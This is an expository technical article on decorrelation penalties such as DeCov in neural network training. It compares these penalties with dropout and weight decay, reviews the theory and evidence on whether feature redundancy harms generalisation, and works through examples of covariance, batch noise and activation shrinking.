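# Decorrelation penalties on neural network features and weights

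## Correlated features, overfitting and dropout

A decorrelation penalty is a term in a neural network's training loss that discourages its hidden units from all carrying the same information. Some penalties shrink the covariances between the units' outputs, while others push the units' weight vectors towards right angles with each other. In supervised learning, where networks train on labelled examples, researchers have usually used these penalties to reduce overfitting, which weight decay and dropout already reduced. Researchers now also use related penalties in self-supervised learning, where there are no labels.

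### Layers, losses and overfitting

A neural network computes its output in layers. In a small image classifier, the input $x$ is a list of pixel values. The first layer multiplies $x$ by a weight matrix $W_1$ and applies a simple nonlinear function $\sigma$ to each entry of the result, which gives the activations $h = \sigma(W_1 x)$. This layer is called "hidden" because its values are neither the input nor the output. A second matrix $W_2$ turns $h$ into one score per class, and a final function turns the scores into probabilities. Each entry of $h$ comes from one hidden unit, and the matching row of $W_1$ is that unit's weight vector.

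Researchers use "activation", "unit", "neuron" and "feature" almost interchangeably for an entry of $h$, as Cogswell notes in *Understanding Representations and Reducing their Redundancy in Deep Networks* (2016). "Feature" is the most useful term here, and means the output of one hidden unit as a function of the input. For example, Cogswell's thesis shows a unit in AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, whose output is high for patches that contain animal eyes.

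Training needs a loss, a number that is large when the predictions are bad. For classifiers the standard choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Gradient descent works out how the loss changes with each weight and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Each step normally uses a batch, a small random sample of the training examples. Anything that varies smoothly with the weights or activations can join the loss:

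$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda P$$

Here $P$ is the penalty and $\lambda$ sets its strength. When $\lambda = 0$, the network trains without the penalty. Increasing $\lambda$ lowers $P$ but also lowers accuracy on the training data.

A network overfits when it does well on its training data and much worse on new data. Cogswell reports that, without preventive measures, AlexNet can reach 99.49% accuracy on its training images and 45.98% on test images. The difference of about 53.5 percentage points is called the generalisation gap. In *Dropout*, Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014) trace overfitting to sampling noise, meaning that a large network with limited data fits many relationships that exist in the training set by chance and are absent from the test set. Changes to training that aim to prevent overfitting are called regularisation. The gap alone is a poor measure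 of their success, since it also narrows when training accuracy falls, and a classifier that guesses at random has no gap.

### Weight decay and dropout

Weight decay in its classical form is a penalty on the sum of squared weights, also known as an L2 penalty. Its gradient is proportional to the weight itself, so each training step shrinks every weight by a small fraction. Modern optimisers usually apply the shrinkage directly:

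$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta_t U_t - \eta_t \lambda W_t$$

where $U_t$ is the update that comes from the gradient and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, the size of the step. Because $\eta_t$ multiplies $\lambda$, the decay weakens as the learning rate falls towards the end of training, a side effect that *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) sets out to correct.

Weight decay does not discourage duplicate features. A rectified linear unit outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If we replace one such unit with two identical copies and divide all their incoming and outgoing weights by $\sqrt{2}$, the network computes the same function and has the same sum of squared weights. A penalty against redundancy therefore has to measure something other than that sum.

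The role of weight decay has also changed. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, contrast the classical penalty with its current reputation for stabilising training, and find that it slows the growth in the sharpness (curvature) of the loss during training. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (2025) argues that much of the early theory and experimental work on weight decay is not valid for newer problems such as training large language models. This is a reason to be cautious about any regulariser supported by evidence from small image classifiers.

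Dropout, in the version that Srivastava and colleagues describe, keeps each unit with probability $p$ and otherwise sets its activation to zero. The procedure makes a fresh random choice for every training example and runs both the forward computation and the gradient computation on the "thinned" network that remains. A network with $n$ units has $2^n$ such thinned versions, all sharing one set of weights. At test time every unit stays on, and its outgoing weights shrink by the factor $p$. If $p = 0.5$ and a unit's activation is 4, the next layer receives 4 half the time and 0 half the time in training, an average of 2; at test time halving the weights has the same effect. (Many later papers use $p$ for the probability of dropping a unit, so the same symbol can mean opposite things.)

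The gains from dropout were large for their time. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, a network with weight decay alone misclassified 1.62% of test images, and the same architecture with dropout and weight decay misclassified 1.25%. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, dropout in all layers cut a convolutional network's error from 43.48% to 37.20%. Dropout gave no improvement when the MNIST training set had only 100 or 500 images, because the network could memorise them despite the noise.

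Srivastava and colleagues explain the effect in terms of co-adaptation. Gradient descent adjusts each unit given what all the others are doing, so a unit may come to correct the mistakes of particular other units. These corrections can fit the training data but fail on new data. Dropout randomly removes units during training, so each unit has to be useful alongside many different sets of other units. The paper's direct evidence is a pair of pictures showing what the 256 hidden units respond to in two autoencoders (networks that reconstruct their own input), one trained with dropout and one without. Units trained with dropout picked out edges, strokes and spots, while no single unit trained without it seemed to detect anything meaningful. The two autoencoders had similar reconstruction error on test images, so the pictures show that dropout changes features, but not whether that change is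 what lowers error in classifiers.

Dropout is less standard than it was in 2014. The language models BERT, GPT-2 and T5 dropped only 10% of activations, and the LLaMA report doesn't mention dropout. Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, trained BERT-base and two Pythia models (160 million and 1.4 billion parameters) with and without dropout. The models without it had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering. Liu and colleagues attribute the general move away from dropout to single-epoch training, in which models see each piece of text once and so hardly overfit. Beating dropout on a 2015 image classifier therefore doesn't show that a method would improve large language models, which train without dropout.

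### Covariance, whitening and weight angles

Suppose a layer has two units, and a batch of four inputs gives these activations:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Unit 2 | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |

Both features have a mean of 4. Their covariance is the average product of their deviations from the mean, which is $(3+3+3+3)/4 = 3$. The variance of each feature, its covariance with itself, is 5. Correlation is covariance divided by both standard deviations, which gives $3/(\sqrt5\cdot\sqrt5) = 0.6$. If unit 2 doubled its outputs, the covariance would double to 6 and the correlation would stay at 0.6. A network can therefore lower a covariance just by making its activations smaller.

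The covariance matrix collects these numbers, with variances on the diagonal and covariances off it:

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are the variances along directions in which the features are uncorrelated. Here the directions are the sum and the difference of the two features (each divided by $\sqrt2$), with eigenvalues 8 and 2, so most of the variation is shared. If unit 2 were an exact copy of unit 1, all four entries would be 5 and the eigenvalues would be 10 and 0. The rank of the matrix, which is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, would fall from 2 to 1 because the two units would vary along only one dimension.

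Whitening is a linear transformation that makes features uncorrelated and gives each unit variance. In the example, the whitened features are the sum of the two deviations divided by 4, which is $(-1,-1,1,1)$, and their difference divided by 2, which is $(-1,1,-1,1)$. Their covariance is zero and their variances are 1. Whitening divides by the square root of each eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, so when one unit copies another exactly, it would require dividing by zero.

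The Gram matrix contains the inner products between the weight vectors of a layer's units, so it describes weights instead of activations. For $w_1 = (1,0)$ and $w_2 = (0.6,0.8)$, both of length 1, it has ones on the diagonal and 0.6 off it. If the weight vectors are orthonormal (at right angles and of unit length), as $w_1 = (1,0)$ and $w_2 = (0,1)$ are, it is the identity matrix.

It is easy to slide from correlated features to aligned weight vectors, and the two differ. Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2013), in *Incoherent Training of Deep Neural Networks to De-correlate Bottleneck Features*, use both quantities, which makes the comparison simple. Leaving out absolute values, for units with no nonlinearity they are

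$$\cos\theta_{ij} = \frac{w_i^\top w_j}{\|w_i\|\,\|w_j\|}, \qquad \rho_{ij} = \frac{w_i^\top C_x w_j}{\sqrt{w_i^\top C_x w_i}\,\sqrt{w_j^\top C_x w_j}}$$

where $C_x$ is the covariance matrix of the layer's inputs. The angle depends on the weights alone; the correlation depends on the data as well. With $w_1 = (1,0)$ and $w_2 = (0,1)$ the units simply pass their inputs on. If the inputs have the matrix $C$ above, the weight vectors are perfectly orthogonal and the features still have a correlation of 0.6.

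A feature's correlation with the label is a separate quantity that measures how well the feature predicts the label. No decorrelation penalty targets it directly, but it constrains the correlation between features. Two features that each have correlation $r$ with the label must have a correlation of at least $2r^2 - 1$ with each other. If inputs 1 and 2 belong to class 0 and inputs 3 and 4 to class 1, each feature has a correlation of about 0.89 with the label, so the minimum is 0.6, which is exactly the correlation the two features have. Reducing it to zero would weaken at least one feature's correlation with the label.

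### From sensory coding to supervised training

The idea that a good representation avoids redundancy came from the study of the senses. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relays along sensory nerves recode messages to reduce redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy here means, as in information theory, the fraction of a channel's capacity that the messages leave unused. Barlow's example has two incoming nerve fibres, A and B, and two outgoing ones. Each fibre either fires or stays silent, so there are four possible inputs and 24 reversible ways of mapping them to outputs. To save impulses, the relay maps the most common input to silence and the rarest to both fibres firing. If A and B each fire rarely, and B almost never fires without A, the rarest input is B alone. One outgoing fibre must then fire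 exactly when A and B differ, so the code produces a new feature, a relation between the inputs, without losing information.

Forty years later, Barlow (2001) withdrew part of this in *Redundancy reduction revisited*. The two human optic nerves have about two million fibres, and the primary visual cortex alone has about a billion neurons, so redundancy probably increases on the way into the brain. Barlow still thought it vital for a brain to detect redundancy in its input, but he no longer thought the brain used it mainly for compression.

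*Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (Schmidhuber, 1992) trains a network without labels, aiming to make its units statistically independent. Each unit has its own predictor, a small network that predicts the unit's output from the outputs of all the other units. The predictors learn to minimize the squared error of these predictions, while the units learn to maximize it. This pushes each unit to respond to something in the input that the others do not reveal. Statistical independence is stricter than zero correlation. Suppose two units are each on with probability one half, independently of each other, and a third is on exactly when one of them, but not both, is on. The third unit has zero correlation with each of the other two, yet together they determine it completely. A nonlinear predictor can detect this redundancy, which does not appear in the covariance matrix.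 Schmidhuber reported only small illustrative experiments.

*Slow, Decorrelated Features for Pretraining Complex Cell-like Networks* (Bergstra and Bengio, 2009) used decorrelation to pretrain a network's weights on unlabelled data before supervised training. Its criterion, taken from earlier work by Körding and colleagues, adds the squared correlations between features to a term that makes each feature change slowly from one video frame to the next. Slowness alone has trivial solutions, which decorrelation rules out. With 300 hidden units, pretraining on short movies made from still photographs cut the MNIST test error from 1.56% to 1.34%. With only 100 labelled digits and pretraining on movies of moving digits, the error fell from 23.1% to as low as 18.4%. The experiments always used both terms together, so the contribution of decorrelation can't be separated from that of slowness.

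Bao and colleagues trained supervised speech networks with decorrelation penalties in 2013, although the move to supervised regularisation is usually dated to 2015. That year, *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations* (Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues, 2015) stated, not quite correctly, that the intuition had "never been applied as a regularizer in supervised learning". Bao and colleagues had tested a penalty on the angles between weight vectors and, separately, one on feature correlations in each batch. On a Mandarin transcription task, the character error rate fell from 13.6% to 13.3% with the weight penalty and to 13.2% with the feature penalty. Their aim, however, was to produce features for an older kind of speech model that handles correlated inputs badly.

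Cogswell and colleagues added the link to overfitting. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-100 with varying amounts of data, with and without dropout, and found that the generalisation gap and the covariances between hidden activations fell together. More data and dropout might each lower both quantities through separate mechanisms, so this result did not establish whether correlated features cause overfitting. To test that, they added a penalty on the squared covariances between different features to the loss, which they named DeCov, and trained the networks again.

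## Is redundancy harmful? The arguments for and against

Cogswell and colleagues expected DeCov to reduce overfitting because they had observed that covariances and the generalisation gap fall together, and because older research had found that ensembles (groups of models whose predictions are averaged) do better when their members are less correlated. Other researchers have argued that duplicate units waste capacity, and have proved limits on a network's error that improve as its features or weights become more diverse. All of these arguments have gaps, and some wide networks seem to benefit from redundancy.

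### Wasted capacity

If two units always give the same output $h$, and the next layer multiplies them by $a$ and $b$, together they contribute $(a+b)h$. One unit with outgoing weight $a+b$ would contribute the same amount, leaving the other free to detect something else. *WLD-Reg* (Laakom et al., 2023) uses this argument to support a penalty on similar activations, since units that learn distinct patterns increase the model's capacity and reduce its reliance on any single pattern. *On the Generalization Error Bounds of Neural Networks* (Xie, Deng and Xing, 2015) adds that many units tend to learn the same few patterns that are common in the data. Making the units differ should help a network capture rare patterns, or let a smaller network perform as well.

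The argument that redundancy wastes capacity fits poorly with the aim of reducing overfitting. An overfitted network already has enough capacity to memorise its training data, and if a penalty frees up more, the network could use it to fit chance patterns as easily as rare real ones. Wasted capacity is a clearer problem for a network that is too small for its task, but such a network shows high training error rather than a wide generalisation gap.

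### Averaging correlated errors

Suppose $M$ predictors each make an error with mean zero and variance $s^2$, and the errors of any two predictors have correlation $r$. The variance of the average error adds up $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances:

$$\frac{1}{M^2}\left(M s^2 + M(M-1)\,r s^2\right) = s^2\left(r + \frac{1-r}{M}\right)$$

With 100 predictors and $r = 0$, the variance is $0.01s^2$. With $r = 0.5$ it is $0.505s^2$, and adding more predictors hardly helps because the variance cannot fall below $0.5s^2$. The last layer of a network also takes a weighted sum, so one argument for decorrelation treats its hidden units as the predictors and concludes that they should be uncorrelated.

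However, $r$ is the correlation between errors, while DeCov penalises covariance between whole features, which also contain signal. Suppose 100 features all carry the same signal, with variance 9, and each adds independent noise, with variance 1. Any two features have a correlation of 0.9, but their errors have a correlation of zero. Averaging the features keeps the signal and cuts the noise variance from 1 to 0.01. The covariance between any two features is 9, and all of it comes from the signal, so a covariance penalty would push the network to weaken the signal they share.

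Hidden units also differ from ensemble members because the next layer can give them negative weights. If one unit outputs a signal plus an error and another outputs the same error alone, subtracting the second from the first removes the error completely, but only because the errors are correlated.

Diversity is hard to measure even in real ensembles. *Diversity and Generalization in Neural Network Ensembles* (2021) gives a theoretical justification for promoting diversity, but also describes the apparent contradiction that ensembles of deep networks generalise well although their members show almost no diversity on the training data. Networks that all fit the training labels make few errors there, so their errors can hardly differ. Their diversity comes from randomness in training, which leads them to different functions, and a diversity term calculated on the training data hardly influences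 learning. Feature covariances do not vanish on the training data, but they are a poor substitute for the correlations between errors on new data.

### Covariance and overfitting

Besides the question of cause and effect, the CIFAR-100 observation is weak because Cogswell and colleagues measured the overall size of the covariance matrix, which falls whenever activations shrink, even if they stay just as correlated. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *On the Statistical and Information-Theoretic Characteristics of Deep Network Representations*, measured covariance and correlation separately in a six-layer network for MNIST digits. Dropout cut the average covariance in the fifth layer from 2.08 to 0.87, but the average correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.42. The covariance fell because the average activation shrank from 4.93 to 2.72.

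These figures exclude activations of zero, and Choi and colleagues note that including them would change the values. The CIFAR-100 network may also have behaved differently. Still, a fall in covariance under dropout is weak evidence that the units became less redundant.

### Generalisation bounds

Several theorems seem to put the case for diversity on firmer ground. They limit the estimation error, which is the expected loss of the trained network minus that of the best network in some permitted class. Laakom, Raitoharju and colleagues (2021), in *Learning distinct features helps, provably*, study a network with one hidden layer of $M$ units and one output, which learns from $N$ examples by minimising squared error. They assume limits on the sizes of inputs, labels and weights, and an activation function that is positive and has a limited slope. They also assume that the outputs of the units,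 $\phi_1(x), \dots, \phi_M(x)$, differ by a minimum amount at every input $x$:

$$\frac{1}{2M(M-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\left(\phi_i(x)-\phi_j(x)\right)^2 \ge d_{\min}^2$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the estimation error is then at most

$$\left(\sqrt{J}+C_2\right)\frac{A}{\sqrt N}+\frac12\left(\sqrt{J}+C_2\right)^2\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{N}}$$

$$J = C_4^2\left(MC_5^2+M(M-1)(C_5^2-d_{\min}^2)\right)$$

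Here $C_2$ limits the size of the labels, $C_4$ the outgoing weights and $C_5$ the activations, while $A$ depends on the number of units and these size limits. Diversity affects the bound only through $J$, which limits the square of the network's output. For example, if two units can each output at most 1 and have outgoing weights of 1, their sum can reach 2, but only 1.5 if their outputs must always differ by at least 0.5. A smaller range of outputs narrows the range of possible losses, which lowers the bound.

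The theorem is about distance, which is different from correlation. If one unit's output is always one more than another's, the two are perfectly correlated, but the distance between them never falls below 1. The assumption is also hard to satisfy, because a single input that switches off every rectified linear unit makes all the outputs equal, so $d_{\min}$ is zero and the benefit disappears.

Laakom and colleagues claim only that their bound depends on diversity, not that it is tighter than other bounds. They trained networks with 128, 256 and 512 hidden units on MNIST training sets of different sizes, and found a correlation above 0.99 between the generalisation gap and $(C_5^2-d_{\min}^2)/\sqrt N$. However, both quantities shrink as $N$ grows, so the factor $1/\sqrt N$ alone could produce most of that correlation. They also found that diversity rose during ordinary training of four ImageNet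 classifiers, and conjecture that gradient descent increases it without a penalty. Their measure of diversity grows when activations grow, so larger activations may explain part of the rise.

Xie and colleagues use the angles between weight vectors instead. They assume that, with high probability, every pair of a layer's $m$ weight vectors is at least an angle $\theta$ apart, ignoring sign, so that 90° is the maximum. For activation functions that are zero at zero, their limit on the squared output is proportional to

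$$(m-1)\cos\theta+1$$

With 100 units, this equals 100 at 0°, 50.5 at 60° and 1 at 90°. It is the factor from the ensemble formula multiplied by the number of units, with $\cos\theta$ in place of $r$.

Unlike the 2021 theorem, this analysis also accounts for the networks that requiring large angles rules out. The best network that remains may fit the true function less well. Xie and colleagues prove an upper bound on this approximation error that rises with $\theta$, and conclude that an intermediate angle gives the lowest total error. But the bound holds only when there are few enough units for the angle. For 100 units, $\theta$ can be at most 1.8°, so the bound doesn't apply to 100 nearly orthogonal weight vectors.

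They tested the idea on a speech dataset with 1.1 million examples and 2,001 classes, using a penalty that rewarded large and uniform angles between weight vectors. Accuracy peaked at a middle strength of the penalty, and for a network with 200 hidden units it rose from about 41.5% without regularisation to 45%. The peak is consistent with the theory but is only weak evidence for it, because almost any useful penalty does best at some middle strength.

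Other bounds improve with less diversity. *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers* (2024) derives lower complexity for networks that show neural collapse, in which a layer maps all examples of a class to nearly the same point and so uses few dimensions. The paper suggests that collapse in intermediate layers favours generalisation. The two kinds of bound are compatible because both are upper limits, and the true error can lie far below either. A bound that improves with diversity therefore can't show that more diversity lowers error.

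### Same output, different correlations

Choi and colleagues raise a more basic objection with their Identical Output Network theorem. Take a layer with no nonlinearity and outputs $z$, followed by a layer that computes $Wz+b$. Subtract any vector $m$ from $z$ and multiply the result by any invertible matrix $Q$, so that the new features are $\tilde z = Q(z-m)$. Then change the next layer to compensate:

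$$WQ^{-1}\tilde z + (b+Wm) = Wz+b$$

The network's output is the same for every input, although the features can now have very different correlations. In the earlier example with two units and four inputs, the features had a correlation of 0.6. Suppose the next layer computes $3h_1+h_2$. If we replace the two features with their whitened versions $u$ and $v$, which have zero correlation, the next layer can compute $16+8u+2v$, and the outputs for the four inputs are still 6, 10, 22 and 26. If a network with a linear layer is the best possible for a task, infinitely many networks with other correlations in that layer are equally good, so correlation alone cannot determine performance.

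The theorem also undermines the argument about wasted capacity. An invertible transformation preserves the rank of the covariance matrix, so it cannot make an exact duplicate useful. For example, subtracting the first unit from the second turns the pair $(h, h)$ into $(h, 0)$, which reduces the covariance between the units to zero but still leaves one of them wasted.

The result is much narrower for layers with a nonlinearity, which most hidden layers have. For rectified linear units, Choi and colleagues prove that the same construction works only if $Q$ reorders the units and multiplies each one by a positive number. Mixing units fails because the order of operations matters. For example, subtracting 5 from 3 and then applying the nonlinearity gives 0, while applying it first and then subtracting gives −2. Rescaling units changes their covariances but not their correlations, so for these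 layers the theorem shows that covariance cannot determine performance, but not whether correlation can.

Choi and colleagues offer two ways round this. They inserted a linear layer after a rectified one, and found that the two had the same average correlation, 0.25, and similar statistics otherwise. From this they conjecture that correlation matters as little in the rectified layer, which is an argument by analogy. They also transformed the fifth layer of a trained MNIST network despite the nonlinearity, and then fine-tuned the weights of the output layer:

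| Change to the layer | Error | Average correlation | Activations equal to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.54% | 0.28 | 36% |
| Rescaling each unit | 2.54% | 0.28 | 36% |
| Mixing units to raise correlation | 2.76% | 0.80 | 0% |
| Approximate whitening | 5.48% | 0.09 | 49% |

Nearly tripling the correlation raised the error by only 0.22 percentage points. Choi and colleagues picked this network from 100 random attempts because it combined high correlation with good accuracy, but one such network is enough to show that high correlation can occur with low error. The whitened network had more than twice the error, but this doesn't show that low correlation is harmful. The whitening ignored the nonlinearity, which then set almost half the activations to zero and probably destroyed information.

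All of this concerns trained networks, whereas a penalty acts during training and can change which function the network learns. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this, seeing no reason to pursue low correlation unless it helps optimisation reach a better network. In their comparison of twelve regularisers, penalties on activations often lowered error, but none did so consistently. Likewise, the sum of squared weights cannot determine performance, because doubling a rectified unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones changes the sum but not the function. Yet penalising that sum, as weight decay does, can improve generalisation.

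Some theory suggests that diversity might help optimisation. *Diverse Neural Network Learns True Target Functions* (2016) proves that a small gradient implies a small training loss for networks with one hidden layer and sufficiently diverse weights. Gradient descent therefore cannot get stuck at a point with high training loss while the weights stay this diverse. The proof requires many hidden units and high-dimensional inputs, and it doesn't address overfitting.

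### Useful copies in wide networks

Redundancy may be part of the reason very wide networks generalise well. In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) kept a random subset of the units in a trained network's last hidden layer, set the rest to zero and measured accuracy without retraining. In a CIFAR-10 network with 512 units in that layer, about 100 random units were enough to classify almost all the training images correctly. About 50 of 512 units were enough for telling odd MNIST digits from even ones, and about 200 of 1,024 for CIFAR-100.

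A linear map from a subset above these sizes could also reconstruct the activations of the whole layer almost perfectly, and the small remaining errors were almost uncorrelated. Doimo and colleagues call such subsets "clones", because they carry the same signal and differ only by independent noise. The units within a clone can still detect different things. The 512 units of the CIFAR-10 network amount to roughly five clones.

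Averaging copies should work well in this case, and accuracy did improve with width in about the expected way. Doimo and colleagues took the error of an average of 20 of the widest networks as the floor. They found that the excess above it fell roughly as $1/\sqrt W$, where $W$ is the width of the last hidden layer, which is also how the standard deviation of an average of independent errors falls. Random subsets of one wide network followed the same law once they were large enough to be clones. The exponent is not universal, since Doimo and colleagues cite earlier work that found $1/W$ in networks trained without weight decay.

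Clones appeared only in networks that were wide enough to reach zero training error, were trained until they reached it, and used weight decay. Without weight decay, the same CIFAR-10 network showed neither the $1/\sqrt W$ law nor the uncorrelated errors. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with its last hidden layer widened to 8,192 units still misclassified about 8% of its training images and had no clones. A large modern network that does not fit its training data perfectly may therefore have no redundancy of this kind.

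Doimo and colleagues propose that extra units in a wide layer copy features the network has already learned instead of fitting irrelevant ones. A covariance penalty would directly discourage such copies. But Doimo and colleagues did not test whether removing the redundancy from a wide network lowers its accuracy, so the evidence that copies improve accuracy is indirect. Width also has other effects, since widening only the last layer of a narrow CIFAR-10 network did not reduce its test error.

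Doimo's thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025), describes wide networks as learning redundant representations "instead of overfitting to spurious correlation". The experiments used ordinary test sets, in which a feature that predicts the label only because of how the data were collected usually still works. If all the redundant copies carry such a feature, averaging them removes their independent noise but not their shared error, just as the variance in the ensemble formula never falls below $rs^2$.

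Results on data that differ from the training set give diversity more support. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) cites findings that a large network performs about as well as an ensemble of narrower ones with the same total number of parameters when the test data resemble the training data, but does worse on different data when computation is equal. The paper reports that encouraging diverse features substantially improved on ensembles whose members differ only through randomness. The networks learned no new features when the method ignored the matrix structure of the weights, so the result may not carry over to penalties on the covariances between units.

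## Penalties on feature covariance, computed per batch

DeCov measures the covariances between a layer's features on each training batch and adds their squares to the loss. A network can lower this penalty by shrinking its activations, without making its features less redundant. Small batches also produce non-zero covariances between independent features. Most later variants are designed to correct one of these faults, reduce the computation, or measure redundancy in another way.

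### How DeCov works

Suppose a batch of $N$ examples passes through a layer of $d$ units, and $h_i^n$ is the activation of unit $i$ on example $n$. Cogswell and colleagues subtract each unit's batch mean $\mu_i$ from its activations, then average the products of these deviations for every pair of units:

$$C_{ij} = \frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}(h_i^n-\mu_i)(h_j^n-\mu_j)$$

The penalty is half the sum of the squared off-diagonal entries, so each pair of units counts once:

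$$L_{\text{DeCov}} = \frac12\left(\|C\|_F^2-\|\text{diag}(C)\|_2^2\right)=\sum_{i<j}C_{ij}^2$$

Here $\|C\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries of $C$. The formula subtracts the squared variances on the diagonal because Cogswell and colleagues saw no reason to limit how much each unit varies. Subtracting them made little difference in small networks but made larger ones more stable. The training objective is the task loss plus the penalty multiplied by a weight $\lambda$.

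For example, take three units and a batch of four inputs:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Unit 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Every unit has a mean of 1, so the deviations are $(-1,-1,1,1)$, $(-1,0,0,1)$ and $(-1,1,1,-1)$. The covariance of units 1 and 2 is $(1+0+0+1)/4=0.5$. The products cancel for the other two pairs, so their covariances are zero. The penalty is therefore $0.5^2=0.25$.

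Backpropagation needs the derivative of the penalty with respect to each activation. Raising $h_a^m$, the activation of unit $a$ on example $m$, changes $C_{aj}$ at a rate of $(h_j^m-\mu_j)/N$. It also shifts the mean $\mu_a$, but this has no effect on $C_{aj}$ because the deviations of unit $j$ sum to zero. The derivative of a square then supplies a factor of 2:

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{DeCov}}}{\partial h_a^m}=\frac2N\sum_{j\neq a}C_{aj}\,(h_j^m-\mu_j)$$

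Cogswell and colleagues omit the factor of 2 from this formula. *Utilizing Class Information for Deep Network Representation Shaping* (Choi and Rhee, 2018) includes it in the gradient of the same penalty, provided that each pair is counted once. The error is harmless because doubling $\lambda$ compensates for it.

In the example, the gradient for unit 1 is 0.25 times the deviations of unit 2, or $(-0.25,0,0,0.25)$. The gradient for unit 2 is $(-0.25,-0.25,0.25,0.25)$, and for unit 3 it is zero. Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction, so it lowers both units 1 and 2 on input 4, where both are above their means, and raises both on input 1, where both are below. If the activations could change freely, subtracting the full gradient once would reduce the covariance from 0.5 to about 0.16. In a real network, the step changes the weights, which alters the activations on many inputs at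 once.

The size of a unit's gradient on an example depends on how far the other units are from their means. Cogswell and colleagues interpret this distance as importance, and argue that this dependence protects specialised features. For example, a unit that detects cats' ears stays near its mean on most images without cats, so it adds little to the gradients of other specialised units on those images.

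The penalty's gradient reaches only the weights up to and including the penalised layer, so later layers are trained by the task loss alone. Cogswell and colleagues usually penalised fully connected layers close to the output. In *Variance-Covariance Regularization Improves Representation Learning*, Zhu, Evtimova and colleagues (2023) instead penalised the output of every block of layers. The resulting features worked better on other tasks than those learned by penalising only the last hidden layer.

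There is no general rule for choosing $\lambda$. Cogswell and colleagues searched over a grid of values and found that the best one varied between datasets, but on CIFAR-100, 0.1 was best for a range of layer widths.

### Shrinking activations

If all the activations in the example halve, the covariances fall to a quarter of their original values and the penalty falls to about 0.016, a sixteenth of its original value. The correlation between units 1 and 2 stays at 0.71. With rectified linear units, the next layer can double its weights to keep the network's output unchanged.

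The penalty always puts pressure on the activations to shrink. It grows with their fourth power, so making them all 1% smaller lowers it by about 4%, whatever the correlations are. Cogswell and colleagues acknowledge that setting all the layer's weights to zero minimises the penalty. The task loss keeps the network away from that extreme, and weight decay penalises large outgoing weights, but neither removes the pressure to shrink.

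Choi and Rhee call this effect "activation squashing". They observed it in their experiments but report that the penalties still changed the covariances as intended. They also tested a penalty on variances alone. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with the Adam optimiser, this penalty cut the error from 26.64% to 21.44%, while the covariance penalty cut it to 24.96%. Some of DeCov's benefit may therefore come from reducing variance rather than redundancy.

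Penalising correlation instead of covariance removes the incentive to lower the penalty by shrinking activations. *Scalable and Effective Deep CCA via Soft Decorrelation* (Chang, Xiang and Hospedales, 2017) first normalises each unit to zero mean and unit variance on the batch, so the entries of $C$ become correlations and rescaling a unit has no effect. However, normalising a unit that barely varies magnifies its small fluctuations, which then count as much in the penalty as the variation of any other unit.

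Zhu and colleagues keep the covariances but add a second penalty, $\max(0,1-\sqrt{C_{ii}})$, on any unit whose standard deviation falls below 1. In the example, this penalty applies only to unit 2, but it would apply to all three units if all the activations were halved.

### Noise from small batches

Suppose a layer has 512 independent features with variance 1, and each batch contains 128 examples. The true covariances are all zero, so the penalty on unlimited data would be zero. On a batch, each estimated covariance typically differs from zero by about $1/\sqrt{128}$, or 0.09. Squaring makes these errors positive, so each pair adds about $1/128$ to the penalty on average, and the 130,816 pairs together give an expected penalty of about 1,022. The exact figure is 1,014, because the means are also estimated from the batch. A true correlation of 0.09 between every pair would produce about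 the same penalty on unlimited data.

This would not matter if the noise were constant, since a constant has no gradient. But for independent features with variances $\sigma_i^2$, the expected penalty is

$$\mathbb{E}[L_{\text{DeCov}}]=\frac{N-1}{N^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma_i^2\sigma_j^2$$

A network can lower the part of the covariance penalty caused by sampling noise only by reducing the features' variances. Small batches are noisier, and therefore strengthen the pressure to shrink the variances even when the features share no information. Penalising correlations avoids this, because the noise in a correlation is about the same size whatever the variances are.

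Recent penalties have a similar bias. SIGReg, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced in 2025, compares the distribution of the features along random directions with a standard Gaussian. For Gaussian features and unlimited data, it is smallest when the features are uncorrelated and have unit variance. *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) calculates that a finite batch adds a term proportional to the sum of the variances, so the penalty may not be smallest at unit variance. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (2026), in an analysis that covers batches of 128, likewise finds that the covariance matrix that minimizes the penalty shrinks from the identity to a smaller multiple of it.

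Small batches also limit the rank of $C$. The deviations of each unit sum to zero over the batch, so the rank is at most $N-1$. With 128 examples and 512 features, at least 385 eigenvalues must be zero, although independent features have no zero eigenvalues on unlimited data. The off-diagonal entries then cannot all vanish unless some units are constant. If every feature has a variance of 1 on the batch, the eigenvalues add up to 512. The sum of their squares, which equals $\|C\|_F^2$, is smallest when 127 of them share that total equally. The penalty is therefore at least

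$$\frac12\left(\frac{512^2}{127}-512\right)\approx 776$$

however good the features are.

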